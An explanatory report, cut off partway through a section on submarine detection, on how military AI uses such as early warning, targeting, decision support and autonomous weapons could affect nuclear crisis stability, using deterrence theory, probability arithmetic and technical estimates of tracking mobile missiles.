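# Military uses of AI that could destabilise crises, and why states adopt them

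## Crisis stability and the military uses of AI in question

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even at the height of a confrontation. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s to describe one way a nuclear war could start, in which two governments that both prefer peace fight because each fears that the other is about to strike. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, write in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI. Some of these systems could change how much a government sees in a crisis and how long it has to think.

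AI is a broad term that Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses for tasks that machines perform and that people once thought needed human intelligence. Most current systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

### Origins in the 1950s

Gavin (2026) reports in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that historians still dispute whether Bernard Brodie, Albert Wohlstetter or Thomas Schelling had the idea first. Gerson's chapter in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) traces it to two books from 1946. Brodie thought of atomic bombs as weapons against cities and concluded that the prospect of retaliation would make war pointless. William Borden expected a fight between air bases, in which each side would attack the other's atomic forces and a surprise attack could decide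 the outcome. Strategists now use the term counterforce for attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and command systems, such as a volley of accurate missiles fired at missile silos.

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), written at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. Most commentators in the 1950s were reassured simply that both superpowers had the bomb. A journalist had claimed that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten stood at separate bases in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack was on the order of one in a million. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, and a missile submarine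 that the enemy cannot find provides it even if every base on land has been destroyed. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a second-strike force, and an attacker can exploit whichever one the force seems least able to meet. The force has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

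The economist Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether mutual fear could lead two rational players into war, and found the formal case less simple than the intuition. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrated the intuition with a gunfight in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, so each has a reason to draw because the other may draw out of the same fear. If both were sure of living long enough to fire back with a steady aim, that reason would disappear. On this view, the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side's first strike could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

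A weapon gives its owner a reason to shoot first if it can find and destroy missiles, but not if it can only hit cities, so Schelling welcomed hard-to-find submarines on both sides. Having fewer weapons is not always safer. Suppose that a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. To leave the country with fewer than 100, an attacker needs a little over 200 missiles if the country owns 200, more than 800 if it owns 400, and more than 2,400 if it owns 800. A government sure of its second strike also has less need to react at once to what may be a false alarm. An AI system that made its forces easier to find would increase the pressure to react quickly.

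### What crisis stability leaves out

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, calls a crisis stable when fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither government a reason, real or imagined, to fire its nuclear weapons first (*Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, 2013). Imagined reasons count because a state can panic about a threat that does not exist. Strategic stability is the wider condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no reason to start a nuclear war. It includes crisis stability and, for most writers, arms race stability, the absence of pressure to build more or better weapons in peacetime. Governments use "strategic stability" more loosely, sometimes for the absence of any fighting between nuclear powers and sometimes for harmonious relations in general.

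Two states can have a perfectly stable nuclear relationship and still go to war, but then, as Horowitz puts it, they do so deliberately. Critics, including Wohlstetter by 1988, complained that the concept of crisis stability treats misunderstanding as the main cause of war. Acton answers convincingly that political quarrels bring states to the brink of war, and that stability matters once they are there, when fear may lead them to start fighting.

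Cold War analysts also took a narrow view by modelling "first-strike stability", which concerns only the weapons, because they could count missiles and estimate the hardness of silos. Acton regards first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, since bad advice, emotion or poor communication can also lead a government to fire. AI affects both the weapons, through software that finds missiles, and a president's judgement, through software used in briefings.

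Governments do not always want stability, either. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo arguing that the point of using nuclear weapons would be to raise the enemy's sense of risk, and that destroying targets would be incidental. This is brinkmanship, which means coercing an opponent by raising the shared risk of a war neither side wants. Gavin finds this hard to reconcile with Schelling's writing on arms control from the same months, and quotes the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, who expected each side to respond with more nuclear weapons until one chose a full first strike. A state today might accept a system that makes crises more dangerous because it hopes to use the danger as leverage in bargaining.

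### From crisis to nuclear use

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and rules through which leaders receive warning of attack and order or withhold nuclear use. It includes the American Emergency Action Message system, which carries a launch order to commanders in the field once a human has activated it. Some states have prepared for launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate incoming missiles, before they land. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s rested entirely on pre-empting an American attack, and the Soviet Union developed a launch-on-warning option from the early 1970s.

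States that fear attack can also take steps short of firing. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. Dispersal protects weapons, but it can alarm the other side. It also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, especially when combined with pre-delegation, which authorises subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. Routine preparations for war can thus interfere with political efforts to prevent it, a problem that CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, treats as central to managing crises.

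Writers on the subject, including SIPRI, usually separate three kinds of escalation. Deliberate escalation is intended, as when a government losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to force a halt. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw, such as a conventional strike that happens to cripple part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent. Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act, such as a faulty warning system that leads a government to answer an attack that never happened. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cautions that truly inadvertent wars, begun without policymakers' authorisation, have been rare in history. That is a good reason to doubt that a stray drone will start a war between calm governments, but it is less reassuring about a war already under way, where leaders have authorised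 the fighting and the question is how far it spreads.

### Entanglement

Inadvertent escalation is easier to imagine where nuclear and conventional forces overlap. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) calls this overlap entanglement and describes four forms of it. Non-nuclear weapons may threaten nuclear forces or the systems that control them, as anti-satellite weapons threaten early-warning satellites. One missile may take either kind of warhead, as China's DF-26 reportedly does. The same sensors may serve both nuclear and conventional missions, as American early-warning satellites do when they detect nuclear attacks and cue defences against conventional missiles. Nuclear and conventional forces may also share bases. Some Chinese missile bases have both kinds of brigade, possibly with common command posts.

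In a conventional war, any of this is easy to misread. If American forces struck a Russian radar to protect their own satellites, Moscow could take the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and send its mobile missiles out of their bases. Washington could then take the dispersal for preparation to fire. An attack on American satellites could be dangerous too. Acton (2018) points out in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* that American strategy aims to limit the damage of a nuclear war, which requires satellites and other sensors to find the enemy's missiles. If China began to disable these sensors, American leaders might fear that they could no longer limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear, and so act early.

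Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, are sceptical. They note that states have often used dual-capable systems in war without inadvertent nuclear escalation, and they reject the "use it or lose it" reasoning behind the fear. But there has never been a large war between two nuclear-armed great powers, which is the case that worries Acton. Entanglement matters for AI because it lets purely conventional systems affect nuclear decisions. SIPRI expects the risk to grow if AI leads either side to believe that a conventional offensive has become more likely to succeed.

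### Six military uses of AI

Six uses touch crisis stability most directly.

1. Automated nuclear launch means software that orders or carries out a nuclear strike once set conditions hold, with no human decision at that moment. The Soviet Perimeter system, by most accounts, went part of the way, passing launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff fell silent after an attack. Automation of this kind promises retaliation even if the leaders are dead, and it may leave nobody able to stop a mistake.
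2. In early warning, AI would pick missile launches out of sensor data, ideally sooner than people can. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, Horowitz notes, because no large record of real ones exists. Officers may also fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.
3. AI that tracks and targets nuclear forces would sift images, signals and sonar for mobile missiles and submarines. It serves counterforce, and an opponent who believes in it may lose faith in its own second strike whether or not the software works.
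4. Decision-support systems describe a situation, predict events or recommend actions to a human who decides. They may include language models, AI systems trained on text that answer, plan and advise in words. SIPRI warns that a recommendation whose reasoning is opaque can bias a decision-maker towards acting.
5. Autonomous conventional weapons select and attack targets without a further human order. Acton and colleagues worry about uncrewed underwater vehicles in particular: with no crew at risk, navies could use them more aggressively, and the other side might be unable to tell whether they were hunting ordinary attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles.
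6. AI can also help people mount cyber attacks and fabricate video, voices or data. An attacker who disrupts a satellite network in order to win a conventional battle may find the victim responding as though its nuclear deterrent were the target. A convincing fake report of a launch could do harm with no intrusion at all.

### Four questions, and the evidence for answering them

To judge any of these uses, it helps to ask whether it raises the gain from striking first, shortens the time to decide, makes a false belief about an attack more likely, or weakens leaders' control. Software that finds hidden missiles would raise the gain from striking first, while software that helped submarines hide would lower it. Earlier warning gives leaders extra minutes to decide, but faster weapons and faster advice can use those minutes up. A forged launch report makes a false belief about an attack more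 likely, as does a warning algorithm that its operators no longer question. Automated launch weakens leaders' control by design, and autonomous drones may weaken it in practice if they exchange fire before anyone in the capital knows that they have met.

These questions are close to the four dangers in Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*: threats to second-strike forces, vulnerable command systems or a fabricated nuclear threat, shorter decision times, and an inflated sense of advantage. The last belongs under the gain from striking first, because a government that wrongly thinks it can win may act on that belief as readily as one that is right. The answers also differ between states. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear domain, which would leave the riskiest systems with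 the most anxious governments.

The evidence is thin because nobody has publicly documented a nuclear crisis in which either side relied on modern AI. Horowitz says the material for an empirical assessment does not yet exist. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Theory shows what leaders would do if they reasoned in a certain way. Technical studies estimate how much of an arsenal a sensor network might find, but not what a frightened government would believe about it. The Cold War offers cases of real alarms, but they came from much older computers. Wargames put people under far less pressure than a real crisis would, and some simulations replace the people with language models. Recent wars show AI in combat, but mostly against opponents without nuclear weapons. Evidence on why states adopt such systems is also limited, because governments rarely publish their reasons.

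Secrecy makes these problems worse, as it did in the 1950s. Wohlstetter recalled that in 1956, when it was already possible, but secret, to make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, the Nobel physicist Patrick Blackett called it unlikely that anyone could. A few pages earlier, Blackett had thought it fairly safe to assume that the military had no secret device that would upset his public calculations.

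## What deterrence theory predicts about AI in a crisis

### The threshold for striking first

A government that fears a nuclear attack can wait, and perhaps suffer the attack, or strike first and suffer whatever retaliation follows. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) expresses this choice mathematically. A simplified version uses three numbers: F is a state's loss if it strikes first, L is its loss if the opponent strikes first, and q is the probability it assigns to the opponent being about to strike. In this version, peace is a loss of zero, and F is the same whether or not the opponent was really preparing to fire.

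If the state waits, it loses L with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is qL. If it strikes, it loses F. Striking looks better when qL is greater than F, which means when

q > F/L

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose a state would suffer damage of 80 if it struck first (F) and 100 if the enemy did (L). The threshold is F/L, or 0.8, so a government trying to minimise its losses will wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. Striking first helps little because the enemy's surviving weapons would still do most of the damage. Now suppose that AI software finds enough of those weapons for the state to destroy most of them before launch. F falls to 30 and the threshold to 0.3, so the government would now strike on suspicions that would previously have led it to wait.

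The opponent's threshold also falls. Its forces are now vulnerable, so an enemy first strike would do it more harm by destroying weapons it could have used to hit back or bargain for a halt. If its L rises from 100 to 160 while its F stays at 80, its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5, although it has bought nothing and its intentions have not changed. If both sides had the software, each would have an F of 30 and an L of 160, and both thresholds would be about 0.19.

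To cut F to 30, software would have to greatly improve the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about races to build advanced AI, includes a formula for a nuclear standoff that can be used to estimate the improvement needed. In it, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation if it does not. Leaving aside the fixed costs of attacking, the attacker expects to lose (1 − π)D. With D at 100, an F of 80 corresponds to a 20% chance of disarming the enemy, and an F of 30 to a 70% chance. Whether any sensor network could raise the chance to 70% is a technical question.

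A state may also expect losses even if nobody fires a nuclear weapon. Ellsberg noted that deterrence weakens when these expected losses grow, for instance through defeats in a limited war or an uprising at home. If W is the expected loss without a nuclear war, the threshold becomes (F − W)/(L − W). With F at 80, L at 100 and W at 60, it drops from 0.8 to 0.5. AI that helped one side win a conventional war quickly would therefore lower the loser's threshold, even if the AI had no role in nuclear forces. Waiting can also look dangerous in peacetime. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if governments believe sufficiently advanced AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to attack a rival before it builds such AI.

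Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, judged American and Soviet forces by comparing the cost of striking first with the potential cost of waiting. They considered this a more demanding test than deterrence. It is more demanding because a force can deter an attack while q is low but fail to deter the same attack once q is high.

### How one side's fear affects the other's

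Neither government can observe the other's q, so each has to guess it, partly from the other's threshold. A state that learns its opponent's threshold has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3 has reason to think an attack more likely. The opponent, expecting this, has reason to worry more too. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both thresholds were low.

Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. Planners who asked only how much damage the Soviet Union would suffer after attacking first could count the missiles as a small gain for deterrence. But Soviet forces could destroy them without warning, so they would add little to American retaliation and a good deal to an American first strike. Both sides' thresholds for striking first would fall, and Moscow, knowing that the American threshold had fallen, would have more reason to expect an attack.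 Software that finds mobile missiles is similar, because it helps a state that fires first far more than one whose opponent has already fired its missiles.

Schelling found that such fears do not spiral among players who calculate correctly. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or error. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, a policy of peace is worth 0.64 and an attack 0.4, so both hold back and each knows that the other will. If one side's chance is 0.8, the other does better to attack in self-defence, and the error-prone side, foreseeing this, attacks as well. Below a limit, which is 0.5 in this case, worrying about the other side's worries gives neither side an added reason to attack. When either side's chance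 of error passes the limit, both switch abruptly from holding back to attacking.

In this model, AI would change the limit, which equals 1 minus the value of a successful surprise. If better targeting raised that value from 0.5 to 0.85, the limit would fall to 0.15, and the 0.2 chance of error that both sides had tolerated would be enough to start a war. Gradual improvements in targeting could therefore seem harmless for years until one lowered the limit below the existing chance of error.

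Schelling found a gradual spiral when each side responds to danger by adjusting its warning system. Any warning system can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and with given equipment its operators can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will loosen its criteria, which makes it more likely to fire by mistake. The other side notices and loosens its own. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every point added to the other's. A one-point shock to one side then ends up raising its chance by about 1.3 points and the other side's by about 0.7. If each rises by a full point instead, the process never settles. In warning software, the criterion may be a single number that operators can change in moments, and no foreign inspector can be sure what it will be tomorrow. Schelling saw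 the same obstacle to any agreement to make alert systems less sensitive.

One remedy Schelling suggests is for a state to visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise attack, or even to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. He compares the two states to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it. A government could in principle apply this to AI by not building a tracking system, but it would struggle to prove that the software did not exist.

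### What an alarm is worth

A warning of attack raises q by an amount that depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the new value. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 cases without an attack, and the prior chance of attack (the estimate before the alarm) is 1 in 10,000. Ten million such cases would include 1,000 attacks, of which the detector would catch 990. The other 9,999,000 cases would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real, so an alarm means about a 9% chance of attack.

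In a severe crisis, the prior probability of attack might be 1 in 100. Then 100,000 cases would include 1,000 attacks, and the detector would again raise 990 true alarms, but it would raise only 99 false alarms in the other 99,000 cases. An alarm would therefore mean about a 91% chance of attack. A government that fires only when the chance of attack is at least 80% would wait after an alarm on a quiet day and fire after an identical alarm in the crisis, even though the detector has not changed.

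Vulnerable forces make an alarm dangerous much earlier in a crisis. The table combines the alarm with the thresholds worked out above.

| Situation | F | L | Threshold | Prior chance of attack at which one alarm reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI targeting | 80 | 100 | 0.8 | about 1 in 250 |
| Only the opponent has it | 80 | 160 | 0.5 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Only this state has it | 30 | 100 | 0.3 | about 1 in 2,300 |
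| Both sides have it | 30 | 160 | 0.19 | about 1 in 4,300 |

A good detector also reassures leaders when it gives no alarm. If the prior is 1 in 100, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of attack to about 1 in 10,000. This reassurance is the main reason to want better warning, but it works only if leaders know how good the detector is, and they may not. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that the probabilities are imprecise where the evidence is thin, which leaves open how a prudent leader should act on them. For AI detectors, the evidence comes largely from simulated attacks. If officers believed that the false-alarm rate was 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 1,000, they would take an alarm on a quiet day to mean a 50% chance of attack when the true chance was 9%. That error alone would be enough to take a state past a threshold of 0.3.

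The usual protection against false alarms is a second sensor. If a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in only 1 case in a million. Two alarms on a quiet day would then mean about a 99% chance of attack. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms also appears on the radar, that chance falls to about 50%. If the errors always coincide, it is 9%, the same as after a single alarm.

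Physically different sensors make fairly independent errors. Sunlight on clouds, for example, does not fool a radar. Agreement between two such sensors is therefore stronger evidence of an attack than a warning from one, but a shared AI model could undo much of that benefit. If one model interprets both streams of data, or two models learned from the same simulated attacks, an odd pattern can make both readings wrong. An intruder who has learned how to deceive one can also deceive the other. Staff would see two confirmations and might reasonably but wrongly feel 99% sure of an attack.

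AI could also change the prior. A decision-support system might combine troop movements, communications and satellite images into a running estimate of the chance of attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that such a tool is inherently hard to build, because there are no data on what reliably precedes a pre-emptive nuclear attack and the software would have to predict a decision that leaders may not have made yet. A system that treated every dispersal or alert as hostile would raise one side's estimate, q, just as the other side was taking precautions. If both sides used such a system, each would treat the other's precautions as evidence of a coming attack.

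### Automated systems that react to each other

Suppose that software, rather than people, sets the readiness of each side's forces on a scale from 1 to 5, and that it is programmed to stay one level above the other side. Both sides start at 1. A faulty sensor on side A wrongly shows side B at 2, so A goes to 3, B goes to 4, and A goes to 5. Staffs who reviewed readiness twice a day would take a day and a half to make these three moves, and in that time someone would probably telephone the other side. Software could make all three moves in seconds. If it had been programmed only to match the other side, both sides would have stopped at 2.

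The escalation spiral between AI systems comes from the rules they follow, and their speed leaves no time to interrupt it. Testing each system alone may not reveal the problem, since each behaves as its designers intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about autonomous weapons and compares the feedback between them to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed and then recovered.

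*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates American futures markets, describes the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers. One firm then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, and within minutes the disruption had spread to other markets. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm set its orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Under such a rule, if other programs respond to the selling by trading faster among themselves, volume rises, and the algorithm sells more in the next minute even though nobody new wants to buy.

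The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that militaries do not necessarily want to remove people from decisions but that competition pushes them to. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) warned of a "flash war" and noted that regulators can stop trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, while battlefields have no such safeguard. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed building similar circuit breakers into military AI. This would be harder than in finance, where one exchange can halt trading for everyone, because a state that paused its own systems in a battle would have to trust the enemy to pause too.

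The analogy with markets is imperfect. Prices rebounded very quickly, as Chilton's statement on the preliminary staff findings recorded, but the loss of a ship is permanent. Other differences make rapid escalation less likely in war than in markets. Trading programs can complete a deal without moving anything, while forces take minutes or hours to move, and most can do nothing until somebody has armed and deployed them. Hostile forces also meet rarely, while thousands of programs trade all day. Nuclear launch still requires human decisions, at least under the declared policies of the United States, Britain, France and China. An article in Defense One (2015) called the officer who doubted a false Soviet alarm in 1983 the kind of "human circuit breaker" that the markets lacked. A flash war between drones or missile defences is easier to imagine than one that starts with nuclear weapons.

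A fast conventional war could still alter nuclear plans. Horowitz notes that leaders who expect to lose before they have time to think may prefer launch on warning or pre-delegation. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh modelled the American system for detecting ballistic missiles and found that accidental war was not very probable under a more cautious policy called launch under attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

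### Why AI need not destabilise

The same theory supports a more optimistic case, which rests largely on giving leaders more time to decide. If missiles take 15 minutes to arrive and officers spend eight of them deciding whether the signal is real, the leader has seven minutes left. Software that cut the officers' part to two minutes would leave the leader 13. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could reduce danger in this way, but only if its risks are better understood, because operators may be unable to work out why a neural network raised an alarm. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgements, and that extra minutes would allow more deliberate ones. The argument is sound for detection, as long as faster advice and faster weapons do not use up the saved minutes.

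More accurate warning would help as well. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer false alarms make an accidental launch less likely. Fewer missed attacks make a surprise harder to achieve, which raises the attacker's F and therefore the threshold. But in Schelling's analysis, when one error becomes easier to reduce, a government can be tempted to accept more of the other. An improvement that made it very easy to catch a few more attacks by tolerating more false alarms might leave both sides worse off.

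AI can also strengthen a second strike directly. Horowitz gives the example of uncrewed bombers or submarines that stay out for months. A country with only a few nuclear weapons might find these more dependable in a crisis than crewed ones that must return to base regularly. The country would then have less to fear from waiting, if it could still control the weapons.

A further reply is that militaries want equipment that works, and in the United States the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has been a main obstacle to adopting it. Another is that leaders want to decide for themselves when a war escalates, so they have little reason to give software authority they could never take back. Horowitz uses both points to question why any state would fully automate early warning. They are good reasons to expect caution about launch decisions, where the danger is obvious, but weaker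 reasons to expect it about a tool that only ranks targets or summarises reports, since an officer can adopt such a tool without feeling that anyone has given up control. Militaries that want reliable systems may also be unable to measure reliability using simulated attacks. And some governments may value automation because it makes a threat to retaliate more believable.

Horowitz also doubts that fast conventional defeat would push states to use nuclear weapons, because plans for nuclear use already assume that the conventional war is going badly and that time is short. This is a fair point about planning, but under the formula with W, defeat seems to lower the threshold for nuclear use whether or not a government expected it. Horowitz concedes that entanglement complicates the argument.

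### Assumptions that theory cannot settle

The prediction that AI targeting makes crises less stable depends on the size of π, the chance that a strike disarms the opponent. If software raises π from 20% to 25%, F falls from 80 to 75 and the threshold barely changes. If leaders come to believe π is 70%, the danger is serious even if the true figure is 25%.

The arithmetic also assumes that a leader fires once the probability of an attack crosses a threshold. Taken literally, a threshold of 0.8 means that a president who is 85% sure of an attack would begin a nuclear war, expecting 80 units of damage, to avoid a likely 100. Many people would accept the higher expected loss rather than start the war, and would count the enemy's dead as well. Others might panic and fire far below the threshold. Ellsberg allowed for impulsive decisions and unauthorised acts by subordinates, and wrote of the framework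 that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions". *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) traces the danger in nuclear crises to accidents, leaders' self-control and their control of others, none of which F/L includes.

The model allows only two moves, strike and wait, so it makes crises look more alarming than most are. A real government can disperse its forces, put its bombers on alert, call the other capital or do nothing for an hour. These options become more useful when software gives it more time. The prediction that automated systems will escalate out of control holds for some programmed rules but not others, and the actual rules are secret.

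The widest disagreement is about how people will treat a machine's advice. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, argues that decision-support systems will be fundamentally destabilising, particularly if planners come to see them as a cure for human error, because software lacks empathy and intuition and may encourage confident action where caution would be better. Horowitz expects the effect to change over time. Officers may trust a system too much soon after deployment, then too little after a few accidents, which could cause them to miss a chance to recognise a false alarm. Experience would eventually bring their expectations into line with the system's performance. On that account, the pessimists could be right about a system's first years but not its later ones, so their concerns would matter most if a crisis came early.

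## Technical estimates of whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

How dangerous AI targeting would be in a crisis depends largely on π, the chance that a first strike disarms the opponent. States keep π low by hardening missiles in concrete silos, whose locations are known, or by concealing them on trucks and submarines that move around. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining both protections. In a talk on the same research, Lieber attributed this to far more accurate weapons, which threaten silos, and a revolution in remote sensing, which threatens hidden forces. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

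Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, introduces a set of papers that point the other way. Glaser reads them as suggesting that the United States has "poor and declining" prospects of escaping mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Both sides of this debate accept that sensors have improved enormously, but they disagree about whether an attacker could use them to find nearly every hidden weapon at the same moment, against an opponent working to prevent it.

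### From detection to destruction

To destroy a missile launcher on the road, an attacker has to detect it, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, pass its location to a weapon, and hit it before it has moved too far. The attack fails if any step fails, so if each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently, the attack would succeed only 59% of the time.

AI helps most with identification and tracking. Software can sort through far more images than analysts can, combine radar pictures with intercepted radio signals, and predict where a launcher will go next. It can also match targets to weapons in seconds. But AI does not extend a sensor's range, bring a satellite back overhead sooner, keep an underwater drone's battery charged, carry a radio signal through seawater, or shorten a missile's flight.

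A launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 20 km in 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. If the attacker loses sight of the launcher just as the missile is fired, the launcher could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres when the missile arrives. If the missile takes 3 minutes, the launcher can travel 2 km, and the area shrinks to about 13 square kilometres. Assuming that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, one warhead can cover the smaller area, but covering the larger one takes at least 45.

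Prediction could sharply reduce the number of warheads needed. If software correctly predicted that the launcher would stay on one road with no junctions, the attacker would have to cover 40 km of road, 20 km in each direction, and seven warheads would be enough. Each junction would add more road to cover. An attacker who could watch the launcher throughout the warhead's flight and redirect the warhead would need even fewer, so most estimates focus on whether continuous tracking is possible.

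### Mobile missiles

Satellite cameras are poor at tracking mobile launchers because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold for about 30% of hours over land. They checked a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once in less than 1% of hours. Launchers can also move between satellite passes. The 21 SkySat satellites of the American company Planet pass over a given place about six times a day, or every four hours on average, and a launcher can drive 160 km in that time. Planet plans up to 30 passes a day, but even the average gap of 48 minutes would leave about 3,200 square kilometres to search.

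Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The system would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years, but could have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated radar constellations in model attacks on a peer and on a weaker adversary. Tracking required 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender could counter it with cheap or existing measures.

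Commercial radar satellites are now much cheaper than these figures suggest. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, although Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each surveys ground about 100 times more slowly than one of the large radars in the 2007 study. At that ratio, 2,100 small satellites would survey ground as fast as the 21 large ones and would cost $10–21 billion before launch. This weakens the cost objection, but it does not show that small radars could follow moving vehicles as well as large ones.

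The American armed forces want satellites to track moving targets on land, at sea and in the air. In February 2026 the chair of a panel on *Moving Target Indications from Space*, published by the Air & Space Forces Association, still described this capability as due soon "if all goes to plan". When the Pentagon proposed dropping a new radar aircraft and relying more on satellites, nearly 20 retired generals objected that space-based targeting was not ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

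Software that searches satellite images for launchers can produce many false targets even with a very small error rate, because launchers are extremely rare among trucks and buses. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software which mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01% of the time could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. An attacker could check each suspected launcher with another sensor, but the real launchers would keep moving in the meantime.

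A state can also make its launchers harder to identify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose vehicle looked, from outside, just like a common articulated lorry, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. If radio signals reveal where launchers are, the state can deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to produce convincing false traffic. Researchers have also altered images in ways that people do not notice but that cause recognition software to misclassify them, and the same altered image often fools software that other teams built separately.

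An attacker may also misjudge how accurate its own software is. The US Air Force trained an experimental target-recognition program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave the program several missiles viewed from almost overhead, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting a 90% success rate. Recognition software has improved a great deal since that result became public in 2021, but its difficulty with unfamiliar conditions is harder to fix, because an opponent can keep its best decoys and camouflage hidden until a war. Fetter and Sankaran compare the Patriot missile defence system in the 1991 Gulf War, which needed eleven software changes before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight. A nuclear attacker would not have time to make repeated changes.

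Even satellites that cannot follow launchers on the road could shorten a crisis. Many mobile weapons spend peacetime at known bases. Bombers do too, and Ukrainian drones struck some on Russian airfields in 2025. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an attacker that detects preparations to disperse may see a brief chance to strike before the weapons leave. Each side would then have a reason to hurry, one to disperse and the other to fire. The same cheap satellites can also help the defender, since thousands of them could relay warnings and orders and would be very difficult to destroy.

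### Submarines and the transparent ocean

Light and radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and quiet submarines give them little to hear. Some writers nevertheless expect new sensors to make the ocean "transparent", so that missile submarines could no longer hide. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a 250 km passage between Japanese islands. The study estimated that a large American listening array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km, depending on conditions and method, and that an array towed by a ship would detect one at only 1 to 6 km.

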